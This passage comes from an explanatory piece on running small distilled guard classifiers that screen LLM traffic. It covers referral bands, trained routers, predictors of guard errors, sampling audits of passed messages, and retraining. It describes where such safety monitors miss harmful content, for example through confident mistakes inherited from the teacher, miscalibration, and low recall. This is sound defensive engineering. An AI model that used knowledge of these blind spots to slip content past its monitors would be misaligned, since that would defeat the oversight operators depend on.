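The operator can instead refer items to a larger model when the student is unsure about them, including some that the student would have passed. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) does this for items whose scores fall within a margin δ on either side of 0.5. If δ is 0.1, items scoring from 0.4 to 0.6 go to the larger model. With a wider margin, the system catches more harmful content but costs more to run, because the larger model checks more items.

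The band of scores referred to the teacher has to move with the threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, a margin of 0.05 refers scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 refers scores from 0 to 0.30, which could be nearly every message when most traffic is harmless. The paper also found that where the small classifier was well calibrated near 0.5, the width of the band affected delay more than F1.

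Referring uncertain items helps only if the student makes more errors when it is unsure. Suppose it is wrong about 100 of 1,000 texts and refers the 100 texts in its uncertain band. These figures are invented:

| Where the student's errors fall | Its errors in the band | Teacher's error rate in the band | Total errors after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are in the band | 50 | 10% | 60 |
| Half are in the band | 50 | 30% | 80 |
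| Evenly spread | 10 | 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the teacher replaces ten errors with ten of its own, so the operator pays for 100 referrals and gains nothing. The middle row is probably the most realistic, because texts that are hard for the student are often hard for the teacher too.

A distilled student is also often confident about the mistakes it learned from the teacher, so it rarely refers those cases, and the teacher would repeat the mistakes if it did. The operator can correct these mistakes only by using a person or a model that doesn't make them, so the second judge doesn't have to be the original teacher.

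*SafeRoute* (2025) trains a separate classifier, called a router, to identify which texts need the larger of two guard models. On WildGuardMix, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.670 and the 8-billion-parameter version had 0.705. An ideal router, which would always identify these texts correctly, scored much higher than either guard while using the larger one for only a small share of texts.

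The ideal router can beat the larger guard because the smaller one is sometimes right where the larger one is wrong. But it relies on having the correct answers, so its results show only what a perfect choice between the guards could achieve. A real router has to predict from the text and the small guard's internal state whether that guard will be wrong.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested how well a second model can predict a guard's mistakes on unfamiliar text. They used three open guards and 13 datasets, many consisting of attempts to manipulate a model, and ran each test on a dataset left out of training. The best predictor with usable scores was often Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model that they trained for the task. Among gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts, the fifth that Phi-4 rated most likely to be correct were right about 37 percentage points more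 often than the fifth it rated least likely.

That ranking is useful, but referral could still be expensive. To keep the error rate among accepted verdicts at 10% or below, an operator using the best predictors could accept only 24% to 36% of the guards' verdicts and would have to refer the rest to the teacher. At Lee and colleagues' prices, this would cost 90% to 103% as much as using the teacher for everything, before paying for the predictor. The datasets were difficult, and the guards were right only 58% to 69% of the time, so ordinary traffic should need fewer referrals.

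### Auditing passed messages and retraining

Users may complain when the filter blocks a harmless message, but they rarely report a harmful one that got through. To find these missed messages, the operator has to sample messages that the student passed and have someone judge them independently.

A purely random sample contains few misses. In the example of a million messages, the student passes about 961,000, of which 292 are harmful. Auditors who read 10,000 of the passed messages would expect to find three harmful ones. If they found three, they could conclude only that the student had missed between about 60 and 840 harmful messages, so its recall could be anywhere from 46% to 92%.

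The operator can learn more by sampling high-scoring messages more heavily. Suppose 2% of the passed messages score between 0.1 and 0.5, and they contain 200 of the 292 misses. A sample of 5,000 from this group would turn up about 52 misses. To estimate the total number of misses, the auditors would count each of these as about four, because they read roughly a quarter of the group.

The other 5,000 should still come from the lowest scores, because the student's confident mistakes are there. Auditors would find very few misses there by reading alone, so they could run an independently trained guard over a much larger sample and read the messages it flags.

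Faulkner and colleagues designed their predictors for services whose operators have promised not to let staff read users' messages, but where an automated model may still be able to read them. They warn against using the predictors' scores to estimate a guard's accuracy, because even the best predictor had an expected calibration error of about 21%. The scores are better suited to choosing which verdicts to send to a stronger model.

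They also tested a stricter arrangement, in which the predictor receives only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message. This changed accuracy by −0.5 to 3.1 percentage points compared with trusting the guard alone. An operator with rules this strict may have to rely on messages that users agree to share, or on test messages written by its staff.

The operator can also look for warning signs without reading messages, by tracking the share of messages the student flags, the share it refers to the teacher, and how often the teacher overturns its judgements. A sudden change may mean that users have started writing about something new. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* recommends monitoring the share of requests that the first model settles on its own, because a system that saved money at launch can later cost more than using the stronger model alone.

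When an audit finds a pattern of errors, the developer can collect similar texts, correct their labels and retrain the student. Retraining only on messages that the student flagged or referred would leave out the ones it confidently passed, so the misses found by audits are especially valuable. Some of these misses should go into the gold set instead of the training data, to test whether the retraining worked.

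Retraining a small student may not need a huge corpus. LeanGuard averaged an F1 of 81.43 when trained on a quarter of its data, about 32,000 conversations, compared with 82.90 when trained on all of it. But a retrained student will distribute its scores differently, so the old thresholds may flag far too much or too little. The operator can run the new student alongside the old one without letting the new one block anything, and use its scores on real traffic to set new thresholds.
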